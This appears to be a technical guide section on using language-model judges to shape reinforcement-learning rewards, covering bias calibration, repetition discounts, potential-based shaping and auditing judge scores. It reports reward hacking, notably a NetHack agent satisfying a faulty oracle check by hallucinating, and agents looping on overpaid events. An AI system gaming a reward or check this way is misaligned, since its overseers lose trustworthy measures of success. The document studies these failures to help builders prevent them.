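A simple check from their experiments that builders can copy is to rank the answers with the question removed. If the order barely changes, the judge is probably responding to the phrases in the answers rather than to the question.

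### Newer corrections for judges

*Batch Calibration* (2023) shows that "N/A" isn't always a neutral input. In a task about whether a sentence answers a question, replacing both with "N/A" biased the model towards "yes", possibly because the two matched. A builder could instead use the judge's average answer over a varied sample of real captions as the baseline.

Judges can also favour particular numbers. In *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026) asked a model to pick random numbers from the scoring scale and measured which ones it tended to pick. They then lowered the probability of those numbers when the model scored a text. They tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and used a rank correlation, where 100 is perfect agreement, to measure how closely the scores followed human ratings.

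| Task | No correction | Contextual calibration | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 61.9 | 68.1 | 71.5 |
| Quality of summaries | 34.4 | 36.8 | 38.0 |
| Helpfulness of answers | 13.0 | 15.6 | 13.8 |

The figures are averages over the five models, using the version that also describes the scoring task when asking for random numbers. Much of the gain on sentence similarity came from Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 7.45 to 47.0, while Qwen2.5 14B barely changed. The improvement was smallest on helpfulness, the closest of the three to judging whether an event helped an agent.

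These corrections address a judge's bias towards certain answers, but salience skew is closer to a bias towards certain inputs. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, compared with human raters, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B overrated sentences to which a language model assigns high probability and underrated those with low probability. The paper's correction improved the evaluations in many cases. In the mine, such a bias would favour captions with familiar wording, which could include those about killing trolls.

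*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) goes further and corrects a judge for many groups of inputs at once, including groups nobody specified. On tests where the judge had to choose the better of two answers, this made its confidence more accurate and improved its choices. For the mine, the groups could be captions about combat and captions about maintenance, but checking the judge's confidence on each would require examples where the builder knows which event helped more. None of this work on language-model answers used the corrected scores to train an agent to act in an environment.

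### Paying less for each repetition

Corrections based on the episode count don't try to find an event's true worth. They limit how much an agent can earn by repeating it. Klissarov and colleagues use one in Motif, which pays

reward = score / N^β if score ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise

where N is the number of times the same message has appeared in the episode, counting the present one. They set β to 3, so the second occurrence pays an eighth of the score and the third pays 1/27. The cut-off ε is the median score.

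With β at 3, repetition adds very little. The sum 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … never exceeds about 1.202, so all later occurrences of a message together add at most about 20% to what the first one paid. Applied to the judge's original scores in the mine, the discount gives:

| Policy | No discount | Divided by n³ | Divided by n³, scores below 0.5 dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter | 4.5 | 1.067 | 1.067 |
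| Courier | 1.4 | 1.032 | 0.8 |

The discount almost closes the gap between the fighter and the courier, but a fighter that kills three trolls still scores slightly more, at 1.046. With β at 4, the courier would lead by 1.015 to 0.972, because its first refill and its delivery together earn 1.0, while the first troll earns 0.9. A different set of scores could put the fighter ahead at any exponent. For example, if a delivery were worth 0.6, the courier's first refill and its delivery would earn only 0.8, less than the first troll.

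Dropping low scores makes the result worse, because the refill scores only 0.2 and then earns no reward. Motif sets its cut-off at the 0.5 quantile, or median. The median score of these three events is 0.8, so Motif's cut-off would also remove the refill. Klissarov and colleagues use the cut-off to reduce noise from an imperfect judge, and acknowledge that it discards information about the lowest-ranked events. If a judge undervalues routine steps, the cut-off is most likely to remove those steps.

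The count discount works better when the scores are closer to the events' real worth. With the earlier removal-question scores of 0.1 for a troll and 0.6 for a refill, the discount lowers the total for the agent that refills its lamp 20 times from 12 to about 0.72. The courier gets 1.50 and the fighter 0.12, so all three are in the right order.

### What happened without the discount

Klissarov and colleagues tested different values of β and ε on the task of raising NetHack's game score. Performance was stable over a wide range, except when β was 0 and repeated events earned the full reward. The rewards from Llama 2 favoured interacting with armour and weapons, a standard way to become stronger in NetHack. The agent's set of actions didn't allow this, so it got stuck in endless loops.

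This is good evidence that Motif needed some limit on repetition, but the failure came from a mismatch between Llama 2's advice and the available actions. The test doesn't show whether the discount corrects salience skew or whether the same settings would work for a task that depends on maintenance.

The researchers also tried giving every message a score of 1 instead of using Llama 2's preferences. Like the other additional methods in that comparison, this version was not competitive with Motif. If it kept the count discount, as seems likely, discouraging repetition doesn't explain Motif's success by itself.

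Counting exact messages is another limitation. NetHack prints "You kill the newt!" and "You kill the gecko!", which are counted separately. If the mine had five kinds of troll with different names, the fighter could kill one of each and earn the full 4.5 each time. Refills would all print the same message, so the discount would apply to them in full. This would penalise routine work more than drama, because the game has more messages for dramatic events. Counting by type of event, with all troll kills in one group, avoids this problem.

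### One payment, minus how often the signal fires

Huang and colleagues designed a reward called BiMI for the false positives that they had found in vision-language rewards. Instead of paying the agent continuously while its behaviour matches an instruction, BiMI pays once, when the match score reaches a high threshold. The payment for instruction l is

reward = max(1 − p(l), 0)

Here p(l) is the average share of steps on which the score for that instruction reached the threshold in episodes from the previous version of the policy. If the model detects "climb the ladder" on 40% of steps, whatever the agent is doing, the reward for climbing the ladder is only 0.6. For an instruction that the model detects on 2% of steps, the reward is 0.98.

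The threshold comes from the scores of examples that truly match their instructions. Huang and colleagues set a confidence level of 90% and state that at least 90% of true matches should pass. But their pseudocode sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of those scores, which only about 10% of true matches would reach. Anyone who reuses the method should check how many known matches pass.

They tested the one-time reward with and without the subtraction. Every row below uses the single-frame reward Pixl2R, and the last also adds the novelty bonus DEIR.

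| Reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.40 |
| One-time payment | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| BiMI (with subtraction) | 0.162 | 37.5 | 7.95 |
| BiMI and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

BiMI tripled the score in Minigrid, where plain PPO had scored 24.9. Most of the improvement came from giving the reward only once. The subtraction raised the average further, but results with it varied by 7.83 points, so its separate effect is less certain. Combining BiMI with DEIR helped most in Montezuma's Revenge, where DEIR alone had scored 0.174. In Minigrid, DEIR alone had already scored 55.5, so adding BiMI helped little.

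In Crafter, the subtraction lowered the score from 10.7 to 7.95. It also lowered the score for the multi-frame reward ELLM-, from 11.1 to 9.42. Huang and colleagues explain that agents in Crafter have to repeat some tasks to survive, such as drinking water, and that the subtraction penalised this repetition. The explanation fits the results, but they did not test it directly, for example by exempting drinking from the subtraction. Even without the subtraction, the agents did worse than plain PPO, so penalising repetition can't be the only problem in Crafter.

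### Work that has to be repeated

BiMI would probably penalise lamp refills only slightly, because they happen on just 3% of steps. If the model recognised every event, the reward would be 0.97 for a refill, 0.999 for a troll and almost 1 for a delivery. The courier would receive about 1.97 and the fighter about 1.00, which is the right order. The judge's exaggerated score for trolls no longer matters, because every event that passes the threshold starts with the same reward of 1.

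By contrast, if the instruction were "keep the lamp lit", a careful agent might satisfy it on 95% of steps, and the reward would then be only 0.05. The reward would also shrink as the agent learned to keep the lamp lit, because p(l) comes from its own recent behaviour. Maintenance often means keeping something true for most of an episode, so its signal looks like that of a faulty detector that fires all the time. A builder can distinguish the two by checking recordings in which the lamp is out, where only a faulty detector would still fire.

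Motif's discount has a similar problem with repeated events. Even at the corrected score of 0.6, the courier's second refill earns 0.075 and its third 0.022. On a longer trip, a tenth refill would earn 0.0006. The agent can still learn these refills from the delivery reward, but the discounted reward gives it almost no help in discovering them.

The discount also applies to the goal itself. Suppose the courier makes a second trip, with three more refills and another delivery. The environment gives another reward of 1 for the ore, but the discounted model return rises only from 1.50 to 1.61. This increase is about the same as the 0.1 reward for killing a first troll, which takes much less work. Deliveries should therefore be exempt from the discount, since the game records them reliably and repeating them is the purpose of the task.

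One option is to give the full score for each refill up to a fixed number per episode. If the limit is three, the courier earns 3 × 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.6 and the agent that only refills its lamp earns 1.8. But the limit has to match the task. With a limit of ten, an agent could earn 6.0 from refills alone, while a courier that needed only three would still earn 2.6.

Another option is to restart the count after each delivery. The courier would then earn another 1.50 on its second trip, while an agent that never delivers would still earn no more than about 0.72 from refills. The count should restart only when the game records a delivery, because restarting it when the oil runs low would bring back the burn-and-refill loop.

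## Mixing model scores with environment rewards

The remedies so far try to make the model score more accurate. A builder can also accept that the score is partly wrong and combine it with the environment reward so that its errors do less harm. In the mine, the environment reward is correct but so rare that an untrained agent may train for thousands of episodes without receiving it. A good mixture would guide the agent towards delivering ore and still make delivery the most rewarding thing it can do.

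### The weighted sum and its limit

The simplest mixture is

reward = environment reward + w × model score

With the judge's original scores, the fighter earns 4.5w and the courier earns 1 + 1.4w. The courier earns more only if w is below 1/3.1, or about 0.32.

The limit on w depends on what else the agent could do. If the mine holds ten trolls, a fighter that kills them all earns 9w, and the limit drops to 1/7.6, or about 0.13. More accurate scores don't necessarily allow a higher weight. With the scores from the removal questions, the agent that refills its lamp 20 times earns 12w against the courier's 1 + 2.6w, so w has to stay below 0.11. Adding the count discount cuts that agent's total to 0.72w, so the courier, with 1 + 1.50w, earns more at any weight.

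A weight just below the limit can still fail in training. At w = 0.3, the fighter earns 1.35 and the courier 1.42. An agent that gives up fighting and makes its three refills, but doesn't yet deliver, earns only 0.18. It would have to deliver in about 94% of episodes to earn as much as it did by fighting. Until the first delivery, the environment reward is 0 in every episode, so fighting earns the most at any positive w.

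### How the weight affected trained agents

Giving the model's score a small weight relative to the environment reward can hurt performance. Klissarov and colleagues trained agents to raise their NetHack game score, keeping the weight of Llama 2's score at 0.1 and varying the weight of the environment reward. The agent did best with an environment weight of about 0.1. Higher weights tended to lower its game score, until it did no better than an agent trained on the game score alone. That agent hurried down the dungeon for quick points before it was strong enough to survive there, which may explain why higher environment weights led to lower scores.

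Equal weights don't give the two rewards equal influence, because their units differ. Motif rescales the model scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the count discount limits how much repetition can add. On tasks with a rare reward, such as finding the oracle, the environment weight was 10 and success gave a reward of 50. By these figures, success added 500 to the total reward, while a message that scored one standard deviation above average added 0.1 the first time it appeared. The model score could guide the agent towards success but was unlikely to outweigh it.

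*Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar sum with a newer and smaller judge. Its system, ONI, uses Llama 3.1 8B to label messages while the agent plays, so it needs no earlier recordings. In the most successful version, a small network learns to predict whether the judge would label a message helpful. Each helpful message adds a fixed reward, reduced by the same count discount as in Motif. An agent trained on the environment reward alone did reasonably well on the game score but failed completely on the three tasks with a rare reward. ONI matched Motif on every task except finding the oracle, where it still did well.

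The best model weight depended on how often the environment gave rewards. For the versions of ONI that label messages as helpful or unhelpful, larger weights worked better on the rare-reward tasks and smaller ones on the game score. Zheng and colleagues chose 0.4 or 0.5 for the rare-reward tasks and 0.1 for the game score.

None of this measures salience skew. ONI's prompt described killing a goblin and gaining a level as extremely helpful, and told the judge to label neutral and lukewarm messages the same way as unhelpful ones. If a judge considered lamp oil only mildly useful, a refill would earn nothing, however heavily the judge's scores were weighted. The gains also may not depend much on the judge's understanding. A baseline that rewarded messages for sharing vocabulary with the goal text performed nearly as well as both Motif and ONI, although it produced nearly identical agents for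 "collect gold but don't kill" and "kill but don't collect gold".

### Reducing the weight over time

If no fixed weight seems safe, a builder can let the model's influence fall to zero during training. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) describes a method called PIES that does this without changing the reward. The agent learns one set of values, Q(s, a), from the environment reward and another, Φ(s, a), from the advice. It then chooses the action with the highest

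Q(s, a) + ξ × Φ(s, a)

The weight ξ reaches 0 before training ends, and the advice has no effect after that, so even bad advice should leave the final policy unchanged. Good advice made learning faster in two test domains. Keeping the two sets of values separate also avoids a problem with a weighted sum with a shrinking w, where the agent must relearn its single set of values whenever w changes.

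The schedule is the weak point. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that a fixed schedule can waste samples on bad advice and give good advice too little time. In the mine, the agent would spend early training on trolls, then have to find its first delivery with little help once ξ had fallen. The guarantee covers what the agent eventually learns if it explores for long enough, which may be longer than the builder can keep training it.

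### Letting the environment rank outcomes first

Another approach uses the model score only to compare episodes that received the same environment reward. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) does this for training language models. A verifier, which automatically checks the final answer, first sorts the answers into right and wrong. The reward model's scores, rescaled to stay within fixed bounds, then distinguish between answers in the same group.

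For the mine, a simple version would be

reward = environment reward + 0.5 × rank

where rank runs from 0 for the lowest model score to 1 for the highest among episodes with the same environment reward. An episode without a delivery can then earn at most 0.5 and an episode with one earns at least 1, however many trolls the fighter kills.

For each question, the researchers measured how often the reward model scored a right answer above a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.79 and the median 0.92, and about 80% of the questions with both kinds of answer scored above 0.7. These results are good, but the verifier already separates right answers from wrong ones. The method uses the reward model to rank answers within each group, and it could be worse at that.

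In the mine, salience skew would still affect how failed episodes are ranked, and at the start of training every episode fails. The fighter gets a model return of 4.5, while a slow miner that refills its lamp three times and runs out of time gets 0.6. A builder could instead rank failures by the prerequisite list, which gives the slow miner 0.8 and the fighter 0.2.

### Paying for progress and charging for its loss

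Potential-based shaping removes the limit on w altogether. It comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The judge scores states instead of events, and the score Φ(s) is called the potential of state s. Each step from s to s′ then adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the environment reward. The agent earns something when it moves to a better-looking state and pays when it moves to a worse-looking one.

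Over an episode of three steps, the discounted sum of these additions is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

Here γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Everything in the middle cancels, which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). For an episode of T steps, the sum is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the builder sets the potential of the final state to 0, the added rewards reduce to −Φ(s₀). The agent can't change its starting state, so the added rewards contribute the same amount under every policy.

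Suppose the judge scores the starting state 0.2 and the moment after a troll's death 0.9, and there is no discounting. The fighter gains 0.7 with each kill and loses 0.7 when it walks on to the next troll. The episode ends after the fifth kill and the potential drops from 0.9 to 0, so the fighter's additions total −0.2. The courier's additions also total −0.2. With weight w, the fighter's return is −0.2w and the courier's is 1 − 0.2w, so the courier leads by exactly 1 for any w.

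The score at the end of an episode must be set to zero. If the final states kept the judge's scores, say 0.9 for a dead troll and 0.8 for the depot, the fighter would earn 0.7w and the courier 1 + 0.6w, so the fighter would earn more at any weight w above 10. The final score must also be zero when an episode runs out of time, unless the learning algorithm treats the timeout as an interruption and estimates the rewards that would have followed.

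If Φ is the estimated chance of delivery, the same cancellation removes the extra reward an agent could get by letting the oil run low in order to refill it. No limit on refills is needed, so on a long trip that requires ten, the agent still gets guidance at each one.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward is safe in every environment, so a builder can't expect the same protection from event scores such as 0.9 for a kill. According to the survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way round this in 2015. Their agent learned a value function from arbitrary advice and used it as the potential. They claimed that this left the best policies unchanged, but later work showed that it could alter them.

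The judge's score for a given state also has to stay the same. Each state appears twice in the sum, as the end of one step and the start of the next. If the judge scores it 0.6 the first time and 0.5 the second, the terms no longer cancel. The builder can avoid this by scoring each state once and storing the number.

### A proof that fails when the subgoal changes

Hounwanou and colleagues apply potential-based shaping to a language model's scores. A planner splits the task into subgoals, and the model scores from 0 to 1 how close state s is to completing the current subgoal g. The potential Φ(s, g) is this score times a constant. The researchers claim to prove that wrong scores in any state don't change which policies are best.

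Their formula for a step at time t is

γΦ(sₜ₊₁, gₜ) − Φ(sₜ, gₜ)

Both parts use the old subgoal gₜ, and their algorithm moves on to the next subgoal only after computing the reward. While the subgoal stays the same, the terms cancel as before. When it changes, the next step subtracts Φ(sₜ₊₁, gₜ₊₁), which is the score of the same state for a different subgoal. The sum then keeps a leftover:

γᵗ⁺¹ × [Φ(sₜ₊₁, gₜ) − Φ(sₜ₊₁, gₜ₊₁)]

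An agent that has just completed a subgoal scores about 1 on that subgoal and perhaps 0 on the next. This leaves the agent with a bonus of nearly 1 for every completed subgoal, which no later penalty cancels.

This can change the best policy. Suppose the plan is to kill the troll, refill the lamp and deliver the ore, γ is 0.9 and the constant is 1. Each subgoal scores 0 until it is complete and then 1. An agent that ignores the plan and delivers the ore at once earns 1. An agent that kills the troll, refills the lamp and then runs out of time earns 0.9 for the troll and 0.81 for the lamp. Its total of 1.71 is higher, even though it never delivers the ore.

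The researchers' numerical check could not have revealed this because its subgoal never changes. The check uses three states in a row, with a reward of 1 for reaching the last one and a penalty of 0.1 for a "stay" action that sends the agent back to the start. The best policy stayed the same under four sets of potentials, including one with values 10 to 20 times the size of the reward.

The check does reveal a different gap. The proof assumes that episodes go on for ever, so that the final state's discounted potential vanishes, but here the episode ends after two steps. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the best policy's value fell from 0.90 to 0.90 − 1 + 0.81 = 0.71, where 0.81 is the final state's potential discounted over two steps. If the final state had a potential of −2 and the others 0, finishing would be worth 0.90 − 1.62 = −0.72. Moving back and forth for ever would be worth about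 −0.47, so the agent would do better never to finish. Scores between 0 and 1 can't produce that failure, but the theorem is stated for any bounded potential.

Both faults are easy to repair. The final potential has to be 0, and the first part of the formula has to use the new subgoal, giving γΦ(sₜ₊₁, gₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ, gₜ). The terms then cancel again. However, completing a subgoal now looks like a setback, because the potential drops from 1 to 0 at that moment. A potential that rises along the whole plan avoids this, for example

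Φ = (subgoals completed + score on the current one) / total subgoals

The survey describes an earlier method of this kind, by Grześ and Kudenko (2008), in which the potential depends on how far the agent has progressed through its plan. The corrected formula has not been tested with a trained agent, since Hounwanou and colleagues turned shaping off in their only training experiment.

### What shaping did with inaccurate scores

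Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, trained agents with a potential-based shaping method called VLM-PBRS. It shows a small vision-language model two images of a robot and asks which is closer to the goal. A network learns a score from these choices. The potential is that score squeezed into the range from 0 to 0.9, except in final states, where it is 0. The upper limit keeps the potential below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

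The researchers tested shaping on simulated robot arms, using Ovis2 16B as the judge in Meta-World and Qwen3-VL 8B in Franka Kitchen. They compared it with the environment reward alone and with the environment reward plus RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that uses a model's scores directly as reward. Each result comes from five training runs.

| Task | Correct choices | Scores added directly | Scores as potential |
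|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 75.3% | Helped | Helped |
| Top burner | 70.2% | Interfered with learning | Helped |
| Light switch | 60.4% | Interfered with learning | Helped |
| Button press | 59.4% | Interfered with learning | Helped |
| Window open | 54.7% | Helped | Helped |
| Door open | 48.5% | Fell below the bare reward | Helped slightly |
| Drawer open | 47.7% | Fell below the bare reward | Helped slightly |

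The judge did no better on the last two tasks than always choosing the image in the same position, which would be right 49.5% of the time. In Meta-World it picked the second image at least 80% of the time. On the button task, shaping beat a human-designed reward with access to the objects' exact positions. A judge's accuracy did not predict whether adding its scores directly was safe. Doing so did harm with a judge that was right 70.2% of the time and helped with one that was right 54.7% of the time.

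The researchers then replaced the judge with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate, and trained 20 agents per setting to open the door. Agents given mostly wrong answers started more slowly than those trained on the bare reward, but they still learned the task, even when every answer was wrong. All the shaped agents eventually outperformed those trained on the bare reward. Müller and Kudenko suggest that any shaping may make exploration more efficient. If so, part of the benefit in the table does not depend on the accuracy of the judge's answers.

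*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* helps explain the slow start. In it, Wiewiora proves that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial value estimates come from the potential. In the mine, a bad potential is like an initial estimate that a dead troll is worth 0.9. Experience can correct that estimate, but only after the agent has spent time on trolls. Hounwanou and colleagues acknowledge that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount.

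Rewards without this structure can do lasting harm. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward functions as code for MiniGrid. The two main faults were rewards that accumulated without the agent completing the task and misreadings of the game's data. When the task was to cross a gap in a lava field, agents succeeded 64.4% of the time without the added reward and 38.2% with it, though results varied widely between runs.

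Revising the code after short trial runs helped on some tasks. On a larger DoorKey task, success rose from 2.3% without any added reward to 97.6% with the revised code. The feedback from the trial runs may explain little of this gain, because putting a fixed list of common faults in the prompt recovered much of it. When the first attempt had the same guidance as the revisions, revising showed no reliable benefit in any of six comparisons across three models, including Claude Opus 5.

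### Score differences without an environment reward

Potential-based shaping can't replace an environment reward. If the environment reward is always zero, every policy has a return of −Φ(s₀), so no policy is better than another.

*Navigating Noisy Feedback* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar formula, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), as the agent's main reward. It omits γ and does not set Φ to zero at the end. Suppose the agent moves from a state that scores 0.2 to one that scores 0.9 and stays there. It receives 0.7 for the move and nothing for each further step. Under the formula of Ng and colleagues with γ = 0.99, each further step would instead give −0.009, which would eventually bring the discounted total down to −0.2. Without γ, the agent still gains nothing by going round in circles, but it is rewarded for ending up in a state the judge scores highly. The formula can therefore be used without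 an environment reward, but a wrong score can change the best policy.

Lin and colleagues chose to reward differences between states' scores because, if the judge ranks the same two states differently each time, training pulls their scores together and the reward for moving between them is close to 0. In their grid worlds, agents had to reach a goal with no door, one locked door or two locked doors in the way. Llama 3 70B ranked pairs of states correctly 89% to 93% of the time, and GPT-4 98% to 100%. With either judge, agents learned faster and reached higher final returns when rewarded for differences than when the scores themselves were used as rewards. Llama 3 8B ranked only 54% and 58% of pairs correctly on the two tasks with locked doors, and agents trained with it failed those tasks under both methods. In some simulated robot tasks with weak judges, using the scores directly worked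 better.

The main worry with salience skew is consistent error, not uncertainty. If a judge always ranks a dead troll above a full lamp, the score difference will be large, and the reward will be wrong even though it appears certain.

### The agent that hallucinated its goal

Potential-based shaping does not change which policies are best under the environment reward, even if some of them succeed only because the reward has a fault. Motif's oracle task shows how a model score can help an agent find such a policy. The agent is rewarded for standing next to the oracle, a character several levels down in NetHack's dungeon. Klissarov and colleagues trained agents on the sum of this reward and Llama 2's score, and about 30% of attempts succeeded. No earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations.

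When the researchers watched the agent play, they found that it almost never left the first level. It relied on the trick with the hallucinogenic corpse, which has four steps:

1. Survive for thousands of steps until a yellow mold appears.
2. Kill the mold and eat its corpse, which causes hallucinations.
3. Find another monster and stand next to it without attacking.
4. Wait while the monster appears to change form, until it looks like the oracle.

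The game's check looked only for the oracle's symbol next to the agent, so it counted the hallucination as success.

Neither reward produced this behaviour alone. The agent trained only on the environment reward made no meaningful progress on the task, which Klissarov and colleagues attribute to how rarely it received that reward. The agent trained only on Llama 2's score played cautiously and well. They call the behaviour that came from combining the two "misalignment by composition". The agent learned to stay alive from Llama 2's score, and the environment reward led it to use that skill to exploit the faulty check.

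Lowering the model's weight would probably not have solved this. The reward for success was already 500, compared with a fraction of 1 for most messages, so the agent was pursuing the environment reward. Potential-based shaping would not have helped either, because a hallucinated oracle earned the full reward and shaping would have preserved that reward.

The reworded prompt removed the behaviour, but the check was still faulty. The rewording had only changed which way of satisfying the check the agent learned. Klissarov and colleagues think the game-score task was less sensitive to the wording because there are many ways to score well. A builder with a narrow goal should therefore train with several wordings and watch recordings from each.

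Correcting the check is a better remedy. After the researchers added a condition that the agent must not be hallucinating, agents trained on both rewards could still complete the task, but less often, so part of the original 30% had come from the faulty check. The fault also complicates the finding that Llama 2 70B led agents to the oracle much more consistently than the 7B and 13B versions did. If the faulty check was in place for that comparison, a better judge may have made the agents better at exploiting it.

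### Choosing a mixture

The right mixture depends on what is wrong with the environment reward. If that reward covers the whole task and is given often, potential-based shaping is the cautious choice, and the builder should compare it with a run that has no model score. A weighted sum may still do better, as it did for Motif on the game score. It is worth trying if the builder can test several weights and judges the results by the environment return.

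Shaping helps most when the reward is complete but sparse, as it is in the mine. The potential should describe how ready the agent is to deliver ore, including how much oil is left in its lamp, rather than how exciting its last few steps were. A list of prerequisites is a good source for this potential if its items can become false again when the oil runs out or the tunnel closes. If the judge can score only events, ranking within groups is safer than a weighted sum because it never lets a failed episode outscore a delivery.

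A builder should correct a flawed environment reward before adding anything to it. Sometimes that isn't possible, because the reward leaves out something that people care about but can't easily measure. A direct model score can then counter a bad incentive that potential-based shaping would leave in place. For example, NetHack's game score gives agents a reason to kill their own pet, and the agent trained on it did so in 99.4% of games. The agent trained on Llama 2's score did so in 33.4%, though this varied widely between runs. With a direct score, the judge's errors can also change what the agent learns to do, so the weight needs the kind of calculation that gave 0.32 for the mine.

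Without an environment reward, mixing cannot limit the effect of the judge's mistakes. Rewarding differences in score, as Lin and colleagues do, at least stops the agent from gaining reward by cycling through the same states. The builder still needs some record of success that doesn't come from the judge, even one too slow or expensive to use as a reward. In the mine, a person could weigh the ore at the depot after every hundredth episode.

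## Auditing scores against ground truth during training

A small audit is to weigh the ore at the depot after every hundredth episode and compare the result with the judge's scores. One audit before training is not enough, because training pushes the agent towards events that the judge scores too highly.

### The error can grow while the judge stays the same

Suppose the judge overpays dramatic events by 0.40 on average and underpays routine ones by 0.20. In the recordings from before training, one event in ten is dramatic, so the average error is

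0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × (−0.20) = −0.14

A builder who looked only at this figure would think the judge was slightly too strict. Training then teaches the agent to seek drama, until half of its events are dramatic. The average error is now 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × (−0.20) = +0.10, although the judge still scores each event as it did before.

A judge's error also depends on whose behaviour it is judging. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, had experts label 1,302 recordings of four language models doing tasks on websites, such as shopping or updating a work schedule. On one set of tasks, WebArena, a GPT-4o judge overestimated success rates by 5.2 percentage points for Llama 3.3, 7.7 for GPT-4o, 9.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 19.3 for Qwen2.5-VL. An audit of only the first three agents would have badly underestimated the error for Qwen2.5-VL. Each figure comes from at most 100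 tasks. None of these agents had been trained on the judge's scores, so the error may be larger for a policy that has been.

### One round of an audit

1. Draw events at random from the current policy's latest episodes, separately for dramatic and routine events and for high and low scores.
2. Hide the scores from the auditors.
3. Record what happened afterwards, such as whether the ore reached the depot.
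4. Have the auditors give each event a true value, based on those records.
5. Subtract the true value from the score, and average the differences within each group.
6. Compare the averages with limits set before training, and act on the result.

The builder should decide which types of event count as dramatic before seeing any scores. The sample should also include moments picked at random from the game's log, because the audit would otherwise miss events without captions. The builder should check the score the agent received during training, not a new one, because rerunning the judge can change its verdict. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *OSReward* that rerunning the same judge on the same recording changed 6 to 9% of its verdicts when its answers had some randomness.

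Hiding the scores matters because a judge's verdict can sway an auditor. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), annotators assessed 106 recordings of a web agent, then saw an automatic verifier's verdicts and reasoning. They changed 16.6% of their own verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. The verifier may have pointed out real mistakes, or the annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation. Distinguishing these possibilities would require showing annotators some deliberately wrong verdicts. An audit can use both blind and informed verdicts if auditors record the blind one first, then note any change after seeing the judge's.

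The limits below are invented for the mine.

| Audit result | Action |
|---|---|
| Every group's error is within 0.10 | Continue |
| A group's error is clearly beyond 0.10, but its events are in the right order | Recalibrate by subtracting the error |
| The order within a group is wrong | Retrain the reward model, or change the judge, captions or question |
| Model return rises over two audits while deliveries stay flat | Pause training |

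Without such limits, a builder who sees the model return climbing has a strong incentive to explain away a bad audit. Even with them, a group with no error will appear to have one in about 1 of every 20 audits if the intervals are 95%, so it makes sense to draw a second sample before retraining.

Audits supply the examples of failure that retraining needs. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to rate robot videos from 1 to 5 for progress on a task. Their training set included successful videos that they had cut short or paired with the wrong instruction. Training without these examples raised the model's average error on their test from 0.845 to 1.450 points.

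### Two hundred audited events

Suppose the agent has produced 10,000 events since the last audit.

| Group | Events | Average score | True average | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic | 5,000 | 0.80 | 0.40 | +0.40 |
| Routine | 5,000 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| All | 10,000 | 0.55 | 0.45 | +0.10 |

The overall error would just pass the limit of 0.10, because the two large errors partly cancel.

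The builder doesn't know the true averages and has to estimate the errors from a sample. If the differences between score and true value have a standard deviation of 0.4 within each group, 100 audited events per group give a 95% margin of

1.96 × 0.4 / √100 ≈ 0.08

The error for dramatic events then lies between about +0.32 and +0.48, and the error for routine events between about −0.28 and −0.12, so both are clearly beyond the limit. Halving the margin of about ±0.08 would take 400 events per group.

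Recalibration lowers every dramatic score by 0.40 and raises every routine score by 0.20, so a troll now scores 0.5 and a refill 0.4. If deliveries keep their 0.8, the fighter gets 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 and the courier 3 × 0.4 + 0.8 = 2.0, so the fighter still wrongly ranks above the courier. According to the removal questions, a troll's real value is 0.1, so the judge's original score of 0.9 was 0.8 too high, twice the average error for its group. The builder should therefore estimate separate errors for the types of event that the agent triggers most. Recalibration also doesn't limit repetition. An agent that refills its lamp 20 times now scores 8.0, so the reward still needs a count discount or potential-based shaping.

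### Combining a few labels with many scores

The judge has scored all 10,000 events, and the auditors have labelled only 200. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both to estimate a true average:

estimate = average score of all N events − average of (score − true value) over the n audited events

For the dramatic events this gives 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. The variance of the estimate is

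Var(score) / N + Var(score − true value) / n

With N at 5,000, the first part is tiny, so the margin is again about 0.08. If the true values had a standard deviation of 0.5, averaging the 100 labels alone would give a margin of about 0.10, and it would take 156 labels to match the combined estimate. If the judge's errors vary more than the true values do, including its scores makes the estimate worse. A later version, PPI++, deals with this by giving the scores less weight when they help less.

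For judges that output only yes or no, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects the reported success rate using the judge's sensitivity (the share of real successes it accepts) and specificity (the share of real failures it rejects). Both are estimated from a small labelled set.

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

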